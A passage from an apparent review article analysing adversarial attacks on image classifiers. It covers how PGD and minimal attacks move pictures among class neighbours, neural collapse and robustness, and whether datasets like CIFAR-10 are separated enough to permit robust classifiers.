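The results for the two kinds of noise also depend on the measure. In the UMAP plots, the noise drawn from real pixel values appeared closer to the data, but Bečková reports that the completely random noise mixed more with the data as measured by the soft nearest neighbour loss.

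### Must some layer move the picture into the wrong class?

Papernot and McDaniel's argument depends on the picture starting out nearest to its own class and ending up nearest to the wrong one. If both conditions hold, the nearest class must change at some layer. If the output label counts as the final representation, the second condition holds trivially, because the label is wrong. But then the change may happen in the linear head, and the hidden layers may never have placed the picture among the wrong class.

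The results for the L1 and L2 attacks suggest that this often happens. The argument fails where it claims that the last hidden representation must have been typical of the predicted class. The representation only has to lie on the wrong side of a flat boundary, as the point at (0.6, 1) did in the six-point example. The argument about paths through a residual network has the same flaw, because a picture can leave its own class's path just far enough to change the label without joining another class's path.

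This doesn't mean that the hidden layers did nothing. The head is the same for the altered and the unaltered picture, so the label can change only if the representation h moves. Call the movement Δ, the correct class o and the predicted class p. The head then prefers p to o when

(w_p − w_o) · Δ > z_o − z_p,

where the right-hand side is the lead that the correct class had before the attack. For the neighbours to change, a training point b from the wrong class has to become closer than a training point a from the correct class. Expanding the squared distances, this happens when

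2(b − a) · Δ > ‖h − b‖² − ‖h − a‖².

The two conditions depend on different directions. A short movement along w_p − w_o can satisfy the head's condition while moving the picture so little along b − a that the order of its neighbours stays the same. An attack that looks for the smallest successful change is likely to find such movements, since it stops as soon as the head's condition holds. If the neighbour majority would change only further along the same path, the resulting picture has a wrong label and correct neighbours.

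Bečková notes that some adversarial examples were still closer to the correct class at the last hidden layer, and writes that she and her colleagues cannot yet explain this. The mismatch between the two conditions shows that this can happen, but not that the mismatch is the cause in these networks. Checking this would require the head's weights and the movement Δ for those examples.

The other condition, that the picture starts out nearest to its own class, is also doubtful for CIFAR-10. In *Adversarial Feature Alignment*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2024) found that the nearest training picture, by straight-line distance between pixels, had the right label for 96.92% of MNIST test digits but only 35.46% of CIFAR-10 test pictures. People assign the CIFAR-10 labels, and pixel distance often doesn't match their judgement. So for many CIFAR-10 pictures, there is no early layer where the neighbours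 are reliably correct and an attack could move the picture away from them.

### Norm, size or stopping point?

Pócoš and colleagues present the difference between PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attacks as an effect of the norm, but the size of the perturbation changed along with the type of norm, so the experiment can't show which of them changed the neighbours. By L2 size, the average PGD perturbation on CIFAR-10 was about seven times as large as the L2 Carlini-Wagner one.

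| Attack | Average L2 size on CIFAR-10 | When the attack stops | Neighbours in late layers, over the three networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-by-pixel search (L0) | 2.19 | At the first wrong label | Slightly more from the wrong class |
| Carlini-Wagner variant (L1) | 0.29 | Near the smallest change that works | Often more from the correct class |
| Carlini-Wagner (L2) | 0.21 | Near the smallest change that works | Often more from the correct class |
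| PGD (L∞) | 1.46 | After using most of its budget | Almost all from the wrong class |

The L2 size of a perturbation can't fully explain how the neighbours change. The L0 attack made larger changes than PGD by this measure on all three networks, yet left the neighbours almost evenly divided between classes. On the fully connected MNIST network, PGD's perturbations were only about twice the size of the Carlini-Wagner ones (2.21 against 1.13), yet PGD still replaced nearly all the neighbours with ones from another class.

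The attacks' stopping points fit the table better than their norms or perturbation sizes do. The three attacks that stop at or near the first success leave mixed or mostly correct neighbours, while PGD, the only one that keeps raising the loss afterwards, ends up deep in the wrong class. This explanation is a guess from four rows, and PGD is also the only attack that changes nearly every pixel. Papernot and McDaniel's traffic-sign results have the same problem, because their Carlini-Wagner attack accepted any lead over the correct class, while their other two attacks had a fixed budget.

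It wouldn't be hard to separate these possibilities. One could stop PGD at the first wrong label, or make the Carlini-Wagner attack continue until the wrong class leads by a set amount, and then compare pictures with equal leads. Pócoš and colleagues ran PGD on CIFAR-10 at five budgets from 0.01 to 0.05, so splitting their results by budget would already show whether size matters within a single norm. Bečková instead proposes following up with attacks that keep the picture among natural images of its class, and with networks trained to resist one type of attack. Both would be informative, but neither would separate the effect of norm from that of size unless the experimenter also matched the sizes.

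Another thing that varies is what the attack tries to achieve. The attacks so far all aim at the label, and whatever happens to the neighbours is a side effect. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, aimed at the representation instead. They took a source picture and an unrelated "guide" picture and searched for an image I that solves

minimise ‖φ_k(I) − φ_k(I_guide)‖² subject to ‖I − I_source‖∞ < δ,

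where φ_k is the representation at layer k and δ is usually 10 steps of brightness out of 255. On CaffeNet, a network trained on ImageNet, the altered source got the guide's label in 95 of 100 cases, although the label played no part in the search. In 71% of cases its three nearest neighbours at the targeted layer were exactly the guide's own three, and in 95% at least two were the same. Here the neighbours match the wrong label because the attacker put the picture among them.

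For comparison, Sabour and colleagues made adversarial examples with an older method that looks for a small change to the label only. Those examples did not lie close even to their own nearest neighbour. This agrees with the idea that a minimal attack leaves a picture somewhere between the classes, although they did not report which class the neighbours came from. They also counted how many active units each altered picture shared with its source, as a fraction of the units active in either:

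| Layer of CaffeNet | Attack on the label | Attack on the representation |
|---|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | 94% | 78% |
| Third convolutional layer | 85% | 60% |
| Fifth convolutional layer | 70% | 33% |
| Last hidden layer | 39% | 12% |

Even the label attack changed most of the active units by the last hidden layer, and the change grew steadily with depth. This supports Papernot and McDaniel's view that the layers gradually magnify a perturbation. But the change measures how far a picture has moved from its starting point, not whether it has reached another class.

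Sabour and colleagues also attacked an untrained version of CaffeNet, replacing its learned weights with random orthogonal ones. In both the trained and untrained networks, the attack reduced the distance between the image's last hidden representation and the guide's to roughly 12% of its original value. An attacker can evidently move an image's representation close to that of almost any other image without exploiting anything the network has learned about classes.

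### Larger networks

In several studies of larger networks, the damage shows mainly in the later layers. *Diminishing the Effect of Adversarial Perturbations via Refining Feature Representation* (2019) reports that a nearest-neighbour rule labels attacked pictures less accurately as the layers get deeper. *Defense Against Adversarial Images using Web-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search* (2019), which searched a database of about 50 billion images, also found that neighbours from earlier layers resisted attacks better. In *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders* (2020), the deepest layers best distinguished attacked from unaltered pictures. *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* (2025) compared the direction of each picture's representation with that of the class centre across the layers of ResNet-20, a 20-layer network. Unaltered pictures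 came steadily closer to their own class's direction, while attacked ones departed from this path, mostly in the later layers.

The most detailed figures come from Park and colleagues, who attacked ResNet-18 and a wider network with PGD at 8/255. At the first layer, the nearest-neighbour rule was about equally accurate on attacked and unaltered pictures. The two accuracies diverged with depth, and by the last hidden layer each was close to the network's own accuracy on the same pictures. This held for several datasets and training methods.

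They also checked, picture by picture, whether the majority of the neighbours in the last hidden layer carried the label that the network predicted. For ResNet-18 the agreement was as follows:

| Data and training | Unaltered, 1 neighbour | Unaltered, 100 neighbours | PGD, 1 neighbour | PGD, 100 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 96.54% | 98.39% | 99.99% | 99.99% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 76.56% | 87.74% | 67.95% | 83.04% |
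| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 74.83% | 81.02% | 96.27% | 98.03% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial | 48.18% | 63.73% | 40.65% | 60.19% |

CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but harder, with 100 classes. PGD reduced the accuracy of the ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network to zero, so the 99.99% means that practically every attacked picture was surrounded by examples of the wrong class. This confirms the PGD result of Pócoš and colleagues on a much larger network. The neighbours matched the network's label more often for attacked pictures than for unaltered ones, especially on CIFAR-100. Park and colleagues used no L1 or L2 attack, so their figures don't show whether pictures would keep their correct neighbours under a minimal attack on a network of this size.

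Adversarial training weakens the link between a picture's neighbours and its predicted label. On CIFAR-10, the majority label among the 100 nearest neighbours differed from the predicted label for 17% of the attacked pictures, and the label of the single nearest neighbour differed for 32%. Park and colleagues still consider this agreement high and take it as a sign that the head depends on where the picture lies among the classes. However, the neighbours don't account for a substantial share of the predictions.

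Overall accuracy can hide this disagreement. *Exploring Robust Features for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) replaced the head of several robust networks with a vote among 50 neighbours and got similar accuracy under attack on three datasets. It concludes that the robustness of its own network comes from the hidden representation and not from the classifier on top. But two rules can be right equally often on different pictures. For Park and colleagues' adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10, the head labelled 49.18% of attacked pictures correctly and the single nearest neighbour 47.82%, even though the two disagreed on almost a third of the pictures. Based on these numbers, the pictures that the head got wrong and the nearest neighbour got right could make up anything from none to about 15% of all the attacked pictures.

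## Why do strong attacks land near another class's centre?

In Park and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network, PGD left almost every picture among neighbours from the wrong class. Yet the attack only tries to make the correct label unlikely, and a step just across the boundary would have changed the predicted label. The pictures probably travel much further than that because of how prolonged training arranges the classes in the last hidden layer.

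### Neural collapse

Training can continue after a network labels practically all its training pictures correctly, because the loss still falls as the network becomes more confident. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, followed this late phase in networks of three designs on seven image collections. The last hidden layer and the head kept settling into the same pattern, which they named neural collapse. It has four parts:

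- The representations of each class contract towards the class centre, until the spread within a class is negligible compared with the distances between classes.
- The class centres end up equally far from their common mean μ_G, and at equal angles around it.
- The head's weight vector for each class points the same way as the line from μ_G to that class's centre.
- The network predicts whichever class has the nearest centre.

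The angle depends only on the number of classes, C. Let m_c be the vector of length 1 that points from μ_G towards the centre of class c. These vectors sum to zero, because μ_G is the mean of the centres, so

0 = ‖Σ m_c‖² = C + C(C − 1) cos θ, and therefore cos θ = −1/(C − 1).

The angle is 96.4 degrees for ten classes and 90.6 degrees for 100. No other arrangement puts all the pairs at a wider angle.

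The nearest-centre rule follows from the second and third parts. This rule is a linear head whose offsets depend only on the lengths of the centres. Those lengths are equal when measured from μ_G, so the offsets are the same for every class and cancel. The nearest centre is therefore the one with the largest (h − μ_G) · (μ_c − μ_G), which is the score a collapsed head computes, up to a constant.

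Papyan and colleagues expected this geometry to make networks more robust. They proved that when weak Gaussian noise disturbs the representations, no other arrangement of centres within the same radius makes errors rarer. They also measured robustness by running the attack from *DeepFool* (2015), which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, on 100 test pictures for each network. As training continued past zero error, the attack needed larger perturbations. The median increase was 0.025 times the length of the picture, treated as a vector, and the mean was 0.245, so a few networks must have gained far more than the rest.

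Collapse occurs mainly on training images, and even there it is not universal. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) found that ResNet-18 collapses on CIFAR-10's training images but not on its test images. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found no strong evidence of contraction within classes on two photograph datasets and two text datasets, even after three times the usual number of training steps. *CÆNL* (2026) adds that a single score for class compactness can't establish the equal angles or the nearest-centre rule, which need separate measurements.

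### Noise and attacks on a collapsed network

Su and colleagues tested whether the pattern survives a perturbation. They trained ResNet-18 and VGG, an older image network, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 400 epochs, long enough for collapse to occur. They perturbed the training pictures with ten steps of PGD at 8/255. As a control, they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 to the same pictures. The noise was at least as large as the attack by straight-line length, since PGD can't change any value by more than 8/255 and about a third of the noise values exceed that.

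The noise barely disturbed the structure, and in Su and colleagues' plots the collapse measures for noisy and unaltered pictures were hard to tell apart. The attack reduced accuracy to zero, and when they grouped the attacked pictures by true label, they found neither tight clusters nor equal angles.

One would expect such a gap between noise and attack in a space with many dimensions. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, 2015) shows that a linear classifier tolerates random noise better than an attack by a factor proportional to √d, where d is the number of input values. A perturbation of length r along the weights w changes the score w · x by r‖w‖, but one in a random direction typically changes it by only r‖w‖/√d. For CIFAR-10, d is 3072, so √d is about 55. Deep networks aren't linear, so this figure is only a rough guide to them.

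The pattern partly returned when Su and colleagues grouped the attacked pictures by the label the network now gave them. For example, the mean representation of the pictures newly labelled "dog" pointed in nearly the same direction as the centre of the unaltered dog pictures. They call this "cluster leaping". The new means were close to the old centres only in angle, and their distances from μ_G varied from class to class.

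The mean of a group of pictures can point towards a class centre even when none of the pictures do. Suppose that every attacked picture stopped halfway between its own class o and the new class p, at (m_o + m_p)/2, and that the pictures with the new label came equally from the nine other classes. The nine m_o average to −m_p/9, so the group's mean lies exactly along m_p, although each picture is 48 degrees away from m_p. The result for the untargeted attack is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

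Their targeted attack rules out such cancelling. They pushed every picture of class i towards class i + 1, so all the pictures with a given new label came from one class. The means still lay close in angle to the centres of the target classes, and at equal angles to one another, though individual attacked pictures remained more scattered than unaltered ones. Park and colleagues' neighbour counts, which treat each picture separately, also suggest that PGD carries most pictures well into the wrong class.

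### Why the distance between centres gave no protection

In a collapsed network with ten classes, if each centre is at distance R from μ_G, the boundary between two classes is about 0.75R from either centre. That is a wide margin, but it is a distance between representations, and the attacker's budget applies to pixels. The layers in between determine how far a permitted change in the pixels can move the representation. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) calls the largest such movement the effective perturbation budget:

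max over permitted δ of ‖φ(x) − φ(x + δ)‖,

where φ(x) is the representation of the input x. If this is smaller than the distance to the boundary, no attack within the budget can succeed.

Collapse does not limit the effective budget. Doubling every representation and halving the head's weights would double the distances between centres without changing any prediction or making any attack harder, because the effective budget would double too. Collapse also describes only the representations of the training pictures. A network can send every unaltered cat picture to the same point and still send a very slightly altered one somewhere else.

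*On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) links collapse to regions around the training pictures where the network's output is nearly constant, which would make adversarial examples harder for PGD to find. But the attack succeeded on practically every training picture in Su and colleagues' networks, so any such region around those pictures must have been narrower than 8/255 in at least one direction. Small gradients may also just be gradient masking.

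*On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues, 2026) studies batch normalisation, a common step that rescales activations using statistics from a whole batch of inputs. It proves that the greatest possible amplification of a small input change can grow exponentially with depth, even when no layer's weights stretch anything and there are no non-linear steps. The proof compares two almost identical batches. One uses fewer independent directions than the space allows, and the other has a tiny component in a missing direction. Repeated rescaling enlarges that component until the outputs are far apart.

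This is a worst case with specially chosen weights, and it assumes that the network normalises each batch by that batch's own statistics. Networks normally use fixed averages when classifying new pictures. Soleymani and colleagues also report that their network mislabelled a handwritten digit after they added barely visible Gaussian noise. Su and colleagues' networks hardly reacted to Gaussian noise, so another mechanism is probably more important in those networks. Gao, Lu and colleagues (2026) give a different explanation in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility in neural networks*. They attribute this fragility to the way networks compress their input into features, and show that a network can have only 1/√d of the robustness of the best possible classifier.

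The DeepFool results are consistent with the zero accuracy under PGD. For a CIFAR-10 image scaled as in Papyan and colleagues' work, changing every pixel by the full 8/255 produces a perturbation with roughly 12% of the image's L2 norm. Their median gain in robustness was 2.5% of the image's norm. So the smallest successful perturbation can grow during training and still be well within the budget that Su and colleagues allowed.

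### How far past the boundary does an attack go?

Su and colleagues point out that an attack designed only to make the true label unlikely has no obvious reason to end up aligned with another class. The gradient of the loss suggests a reason. For a picture of class o, the loss rises fastest when the representation h moves in the direction

Σ_k p_k w_k − w_o,

where p_k is the probability the network gives to class k. Once a wrong class p has most of the probability, this direction is close to w_p − w_o. In a collapsed network the weights point the same way as the centres, so w_p − w_o is parallel to μ_p − μ_o, the straight line from the correct centre to the wrong one. An attack that keeps raising the loss would tend to carry the picture along that line.

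PGD changes pixels, though, and the layers may keep h from following the line exactly. The gradient also doesn't explain why the attack would stop near the wrong centre instead of overshooting it. The uneven distances of the attacked means from μ_G may mean that some pictures fall short and others go too far.

For a ten-class network with perfect collapse, the positions along the line are as follows:

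| Share of the way to the wrong centre | Angle to the correct centre | Angle to the wrong centre | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0° | 96° | Correct |
| One quarter | 19° | 77° | Correct |
| One half | 48° | 48° | Tie |
| Three quarters | 77° | 19° | Wrong |
| All | 96° | 0° | Wrong |

This could reconcile cluster leaping with Pócoš and colleagues' finding that some attacks leave a picture among neighbours of its own class. A minimal attack such as Carlini-Wagner or DeepFool stops just past the halfway point, where the picture is about equally close to both centres. PGD uses its remaining steps to move the picture further into the wrong class. No experiment has yet compared the two kinds of attack on the same collapsed network, so this explanation is an inference.

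The stopping point can't be the whole explanation, because with perfect collapse the label and the nearest centre always agree. For a picture to have a wrong label but neighbours mostly from the correct class, the classes must still have some spread, or the head must be slightly misaligned with the class centres. Both are likely in the small networks that Pócoš and colleagues used. A small mismatch can decide whether the neighbours agree with the label when the picture is near the halfway point, but it rarely matters deep inside the wrong class.

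Su and colleagues also attacked their ordinary networks at several budgets from 2/255 to 8/255, and the collapse measures worsened steadily as the budget grew, which gives the inference some support. But these measures group pictures by true label, so they show how far pictures moved from the correct class without showing whether they moved close to another. Stopping PGD at the first wrong label would test the inference more directly here too. If the inference is right, a typical picture in a collapsed network would lie roughly 48 degrees from both centres when the attack stopped, and continuing the attack would bring it closer to the wrong one.

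### Nearest centres in early layers

In the first few layers, by contrast, Su and colleagues found that attacked and unaltered pictures clustered to the same modest degree. They also built a nearest-centre classifier at each layer from the representations of the unaltered training pictures. In the early layers of ordinary networks, this classifier labelled about 40% of the attacked pictures correctly, on both training and test data, while the network itself labelled almost none of the attacked training pictures correctly.

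The 40% does not measure robust accuracy, because PGD made those examples to fool the full network and its loss did not include the early centres. An attacker could target the early-layer classifier by running PGD on the distances to its centres, which are just as easy to differentiate. Sabour and colleagues' attack on hidden representations suggests that this could work well. Attacked and unaltered pictures also have such similar representations at these layers that 40% may not be far below the simple classifier's accuracy without any attack. The early layers of adversarially trained networks gave lower figures, but Su and colleagues caution against comparing them directly.

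*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) makes a stronger claim for distance-based rules and tests them under direct attack. Wang replaced the head of a ResNet-34 with a rule based on straight-line distance to class centres and trained the network normally. Under APGD, the refined version of PGD in AutoAttack, it kept high accuracy at small budgets that ruined the accuracy of a network with an ordinary head. Wang attributes this to distances changing proportionally less than linear scores when the representation moves by a given amount.

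That doesn't explain much about the labels, which depend on which class scores best, not on the proportion by which any one score changes. For fixed representations, a nearest-centre rule is another linear head, so any real advantage must come from better-placed boundaries or from different representations learned in training. The distance rule may also give APGD poor gradients. A later version of the method builds some of its centres from the batch under test. Wang acknowledges that this version could have the same problem and also attacks it through substitute models.

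### Robustness with and without collapse

Adversarial training also produced collapse. Su and colleagues trained networks on attacked pictures until the networks labelled them all correctly, and found equal angles between the class centres for both unaltered and attacked training pictures. The two sets of centres pointed in the same directions, although the attacked pictures were more spread out around theirs. We would expect this when the network labels both sets correctly and collapses on both, because the head has only one weight vector per class for both centres to align with.

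The match did not hold on test pictures, where robust accuracy was below 40% and the attacked pictures no longer formed the equal-angle pattern. The coinciding centres are therefore evidence that the network has fitted its perturbed training pictures, which is a much weaker result than resisting attacks on new ones.

A third group of networks became robust without collapsing. Su and colleagues trained them with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that minimises

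L(f(x), y) + β · KL(f(x), f(x′)),

where x′ is a perturbed copy of x and KL measures how much the network's probabilities for the two differ. The first term rewards correct labels on unaltered pictures and the second rewards stable predictions, with β = 6 setting the balance. Training drove both terms towards zero, yet the measured spread within classes stayed about ten times as large as after adversarial training, relative to the distances between them. The centres didn't approach equal angles either. The same thing happened on CIFAR-100 and for attacks with an L2 budget.

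Collapse is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for robustness. The ordinary networks had collapsed almost completely on their training pictures but still mislabelled those pictures under attack. The TRADES networks resisted attacks without collapsing. Collapse might still help some networks under some kinds of training.

Some recent defences nevertheless try to impose a particular geometry. *3D-ANC* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) classifies objects from three-dimensional point clouds. It keeps the angles between the head's weight vectors equal throughout training, and also filters out stray points before classifying. For the DGCNN network, the defence raised average accuracy under five attacks from 27.2% to 80.9%. Accuracy was only 31.9% and 28.4% under two attacks designed to preserve the object's shape, and a rival defence based on mixing training examples did better against both.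 All nine attacks tested are older than the defence, and an adaptive attack might lower the figures considerably.

Researchers also disagree about whether equal angles are the right target. *CCAR* (2026) argues that this pattern spreads each class's information over all dimensions. It instead gives each class its own block of dimensions, which leaves nearly empty regions meant to absorb perturbations. Their success depends on how far an attacker can move the representation, which the layout of the classes doesn't determine.

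## Are the classes too close together in the data?

The attacks described so far succeed because a small change in the pixels moves a hidden representation a long way. If some cat picture were within a few brightness steps of some dog picture, this would be unavoidable. Any classifier that labelled both correctly would have to change its answer somewhere between them, so an attacker could always switch the label with a small change to the pixels. Whether such pairs exist depends only on the pictures, so one can check a dataset for them by measuring the distances between pictures of different classes.

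### How far apart the classes lie

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, call data r-separated if any two examples of different classes lie at least 2r apart:

dist(x, x′) ≥ 2r whenever x and x′ belong to different classes.

The factor of two accounts for an attacker moving each example by up to r toward the other. Yang and colleagues searched four datasets for the closest pairs, using L∞ distance with brightness scaled from 0 to 1. Restricted ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet grouped into nine broad classes.

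| Data | Usual budget ε | Closest pair of different classes, training set | Closest pair, test to training | r as a multiple of ε (training set) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 3.4 |
| House numbers | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 18 |

In CIFAR-10, any two training images from different classes differ by at least 54 out of 255 brightness steps in at least one pixel value, while the usual attack budget allows each value to change by only 8. The budget should be compared with half the distance between classes, which is only one and a half times the budget for the house-number dataset, SVHN. Yang and colleagues use the whole distance when they describe the separation as three to seven times the usual budget.

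These figures exclude a few duplicate images with conflicting labels. One house number appeared twice in the training set, labelled "1" and then "5", and Restricted ImageNet had three such pairs. No classifier can label both copies correctly, even without an attacker. But with so few pairs among tens or hundreds of thousands of pictures, they can't explain why attacks succeed on nearly every picture.

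L∞ separation is a weak property, though, because one very different pixel is enough to put two pictures far apart. When Yang and colleagues gave the pictures random labels, the closest CIFAR-10 training pictures with different labels were still 0.125 apart, twice the distance needed to withstand an 8/255 attack. The average distance from a training picture to the nearest one with a different label was 0.476 with random labels and 0.479 with the real ones. The separation on CIFAR-10 therefore exists mostly because hardly any two pictures are close to each other, whatever they show.

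### Separated classes allow a robust classifier

Yang and colleagues prove that if the classes are r-separated, some classifier labels every example correctly, even under any perturbation smaller than r. Their classifier measures the distance from the input to the nearest member of each class and picks the class with the smallest distance.

Take a picture x of class y, and let an attacker move it a distance s to x′. Before the attack, x is at distance zero from its own class, because it is a member. Afterwards,

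dist(x′, class y) ≤ s.

Every member of another class j started at least 2r away from x. By the triangle inequality, a move of length s can bring it closer by at most s, so

dist(x′, class j) ≥ 2r − s.

The correct class is therefore still the nearest as long as s < 2r − s, or s < r. With the CIFAR-10 figures, an attack of 8 steps leaves a training picture at most 8 steps from its own class and at least 46 from any other. When s = r, the two distances can be equal. Yang and colleagues include this case in their theorem, but it needs a rule for breaking ties.

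The scores of this classifier also change gradually. Dividing each distance by r doesn't change which is smallest, and a move of length s then changes each score by at most s/r. The scores are therefore locally Lipschitz, which means that their slope is limited near each point. So a classifier can be accurate on separated data without its scores changing steeply anywhere near the examples.

This result bears on a dispute about whether making a classifier robust must make it less accurate. Dimitris Tsipras and others constructed a problem in which any highly accurate classifier must be fragile. Yang and colleagues reply that the classes in that problem overlap. Most of its features come from bell-shaped distributions whose centres are 2r apart but whose tails extend without limit, and the proof only covers budgets of at least 2r. The four image datasets have no such overlap at the usual budgets.

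The theorem treats the original label as correct even for attacked images that people would no longer put in that class. A classifier can give such an image the original label, but it's doubtful that anyone should want it to.

### Why training may not find it

The theorem implies little about learning, as the randomly labelled pictures show. The CIFAR-10 training pictures stay separated under random labels, so a classifier exists that reproduces all those labels and resists every 8/255 attack on those pictures. It would be useless for new pictures because the labels follow no pattern.

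The proof also uses the distance to the complete class, which includes every cat picture that could ever turn up. Yang and colleagues call this the support of the class. A real classifier has only a finite sample of it. Measuring distances to the training pictures instead gives an ordinary nearest-neighbour rule, and a new cat picture is no longer at distance zero from the cats. The measured separation between classes also comes from a finite sample, and adding pictures can reduce it but never increase it. Yang and colleagues accept that the true classes may be closer together than their samples, but argue that close pairs must be rare if none appear in the test sets.

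One experiment checked whether a neural network can represent a robust solution by training networks on data that included the test pictures. On CIFAR-10, the trained network labelled 100.00% of the pictures correctly without an attack and 99.99% under attack. This rules out the explanation that networks of this kind are too limited to be robust on CIFAR-10, though it does not measure performance on new pictures.

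Networks trained in the normal way fell short mainly on new pictures. Yang and colleagues estimated how steeply each CIFAR-10 network's scores could change within the budget and compared this with its accuracy under ten steps of PGD:

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Estimated slope on test pictures | Accuracy on attacked test pictures | Accuracy on attacked training pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 425.71 | 0.00% | 0.00% |
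| Adversarial | 26.23 | 43.51% | 93.45% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 13.05 | 48.58% | 91.23% |

The ordinary network's scores changed far too sharply as the input changed. The two robust methods corrected most of this problem and resisted attacks on the training pictures well, but they lost half of this robustness on the test pictures. Dropout, which switches off random units during training to discourage memorising, raised the TRADES network's robustness from 48.58% to 52.32% but slightly lowered that of the adversarially trained network. The network at the top of the leaderboard has since gained much more from far more training data. This supports Yang and colleagues' view that the data permit robust classifiers, but current training generalises too poorly to find them.

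### Separated but not clustered

Park and colleagues object that separation is not enough, because a picture can be far from every other class but even further from the other pictures in its own. For example, if pictures are points on a line, class A could consist of 0 and 10, and class B of 6 and 16. Members of different classes are at least 4 apart, so r = 2. If the training data contain 0, 6 and 16 but not 10, a new picture at 10 is 10 away from the only known A and 4 away from the nearest B, so a nearest-neighbour rule mislabels it even without an attack. The classifier in the proof labels it correctly only because it is built using the fact that 10 belongs to A.

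To exclude such cases, Park and colleagues define a class as R-clustered if no two of its members are more than 2R apart, and call data aligned if they are both r-separated and R-clustered with r > R. A nearest-neighbour rule makes no mistakes on aligned data, because every training picture of the right class is within 2R of the new picture and every training picture of a wrong class is at least 2r away.

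None of the collections they measured comes close to this. By L∞ distance, every class contains two pictures that are 1.0 apart, the largest distance possible. By straight-line distance, the closest CIFAR-10 pictures of different classes are 2.8 apart, while the two most distant members of a class are between 46 and 52 apart. The accuracy of the nearest-neighbour rule on raw pixels depends heavily on the norm:

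| Data | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 82.23% | 96.31% | 96.92% | 78.92% |
| CIFAR-10 | 27.06% | 39.59% | 35.46% | 18.23% |
| CIFAR-100 | 11.23% | 19.83% | 17.56% | 4.53% |

More than four-fifths of CIFAR-10's test images are closer in L∞ to a training image of another class than to any of their own class, although Yang and colleagues found the dataset comfortably separated in that norm.

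Alignment is a much stricter condition than the rule needs, however. To label a new picture correctly, the rule needs only one close training picture of the same class, however far away the most distant one is. MNIST isn't aligned in straight-line distance either, with a smallest gap of 2.4 between classes and class widths of 14 to 16, yet the rule is almost 97% accurate there. Nor are the classes aligned in the last hidden layer of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, where Park and colleagues measured gaps between classes of 1.4 to 9.0 and class widths of 20 to 23. The nearest neighbour still gave the right label for 92.65% of unaltered test pictures.

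The widest distance within a class is therefore a poor guide, as is the narrowest gap between classes, which depends on a single pair of pictures. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn et al., 2023), a survey of 77 papers on how data affect robustness, notes that researchers have no standard way to measure separation. It also reports that robust accuracy tends to be higher when members of a class lie close together, and that attackers commonly find adversarial examples where data are sparse. Both findings fit the idea that the distance to the nearest training picture of the same class matters most.

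Park and colleagues conclude that, contrary to Yang and colleagues, the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is built into the pixel data. Their figures don't establish this, because the network in the comparison starts from the same pixels and labels 92.87% of unaltered pictures correctly, so the pixels contain the information needed for that accuracy. Their result also doesn't affect the existence proof, because the proof never relied on the training pictures alone.

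### Why nearest neighbours are easy to change

The triangle inequality also gives a guarantee for a nearest-neighbour rule on a new picture. If the nearest training picture of its own class is at distance d_own and the nearest of any other class at d_other, the label is safe against every perturbation smaller than

(d_other − d_own) / 2.

For a training picture, d_own is zero, so the guaranteed radius is at least r. But the two distances may be almost equal for a new picture, and then the guaranteed radius is close to zero, however well separated the classes are.

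Near-equal distances are normal where the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), the measure of how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance, is high. Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues (2016), in *The Vulnerability of Learning to Adversarial Perturbation Increases with Intrinsic Dimensionality*, work out what follows for an attacker. The attacker picks the k-th nearest neighbour of a picture and moves the picture straight towards it. In the limit of very large samples, that neighbour is expected to become the nearest one once the picture has covered a share of the way equal to

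1 − (2k)^(−2/LID).

The theorem applies when this share is below one half. It falls quickly as LID rises:

| LID around the picture | Moving towards the 10th nearest neighbour | Moving towards the 100th |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 26% | 41% |
| 50 | 11% | 19% |
| 100 | 6% | 10% |

A simple case shows why. Suppose that the nearest neighbour is at distance u and the target at distance v, in directions at right angles to each other. After the picture has covered a share a of the way, its squared distance is (1 − a)²v² to the target and u² + a²v² to the old neighbour. The target is the closer of the two once

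a > ½ (1 − u²/v²).

With an LID of 100, the tenth neighbour is typically about 2% further away than the first, so a step of a little over 2% is enough in this arrangement. The theorem's 6% allows for less favourable arrangements.

Amsaleg and colleagues checked the trend on up to a billion random points and on three real collections. On a billion image descriptors of 128 numbers each, only 22 of 10,000 test points needed a larger move than the formula predicts. For features that deep networks had extracted from ImageNet and CIFAR-10 pictures, the required share again fell as LID rose, but more slowly than the formula predicts, which they attribute to the smaller samples. The experiment moved points in feature space, so it doesn't show how many pixels an attacker would have to change. They conjecture that the result extends to the labels of deep networks.

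They also describe the vulnerability as inevitable when both the amount of data and its intrinsic dimensionality grow. This is true for the order of the neighbours, but not necessarily for the label. The theorem fixes k while the sample grows, so the k-th neighbour gets closer to the picture. If the classes are separated, all k neighbours will come from the picture's own class once the sample is large enough, and swapping them won't change the prediction.

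### How much data would a nearest-neighbour rule need?

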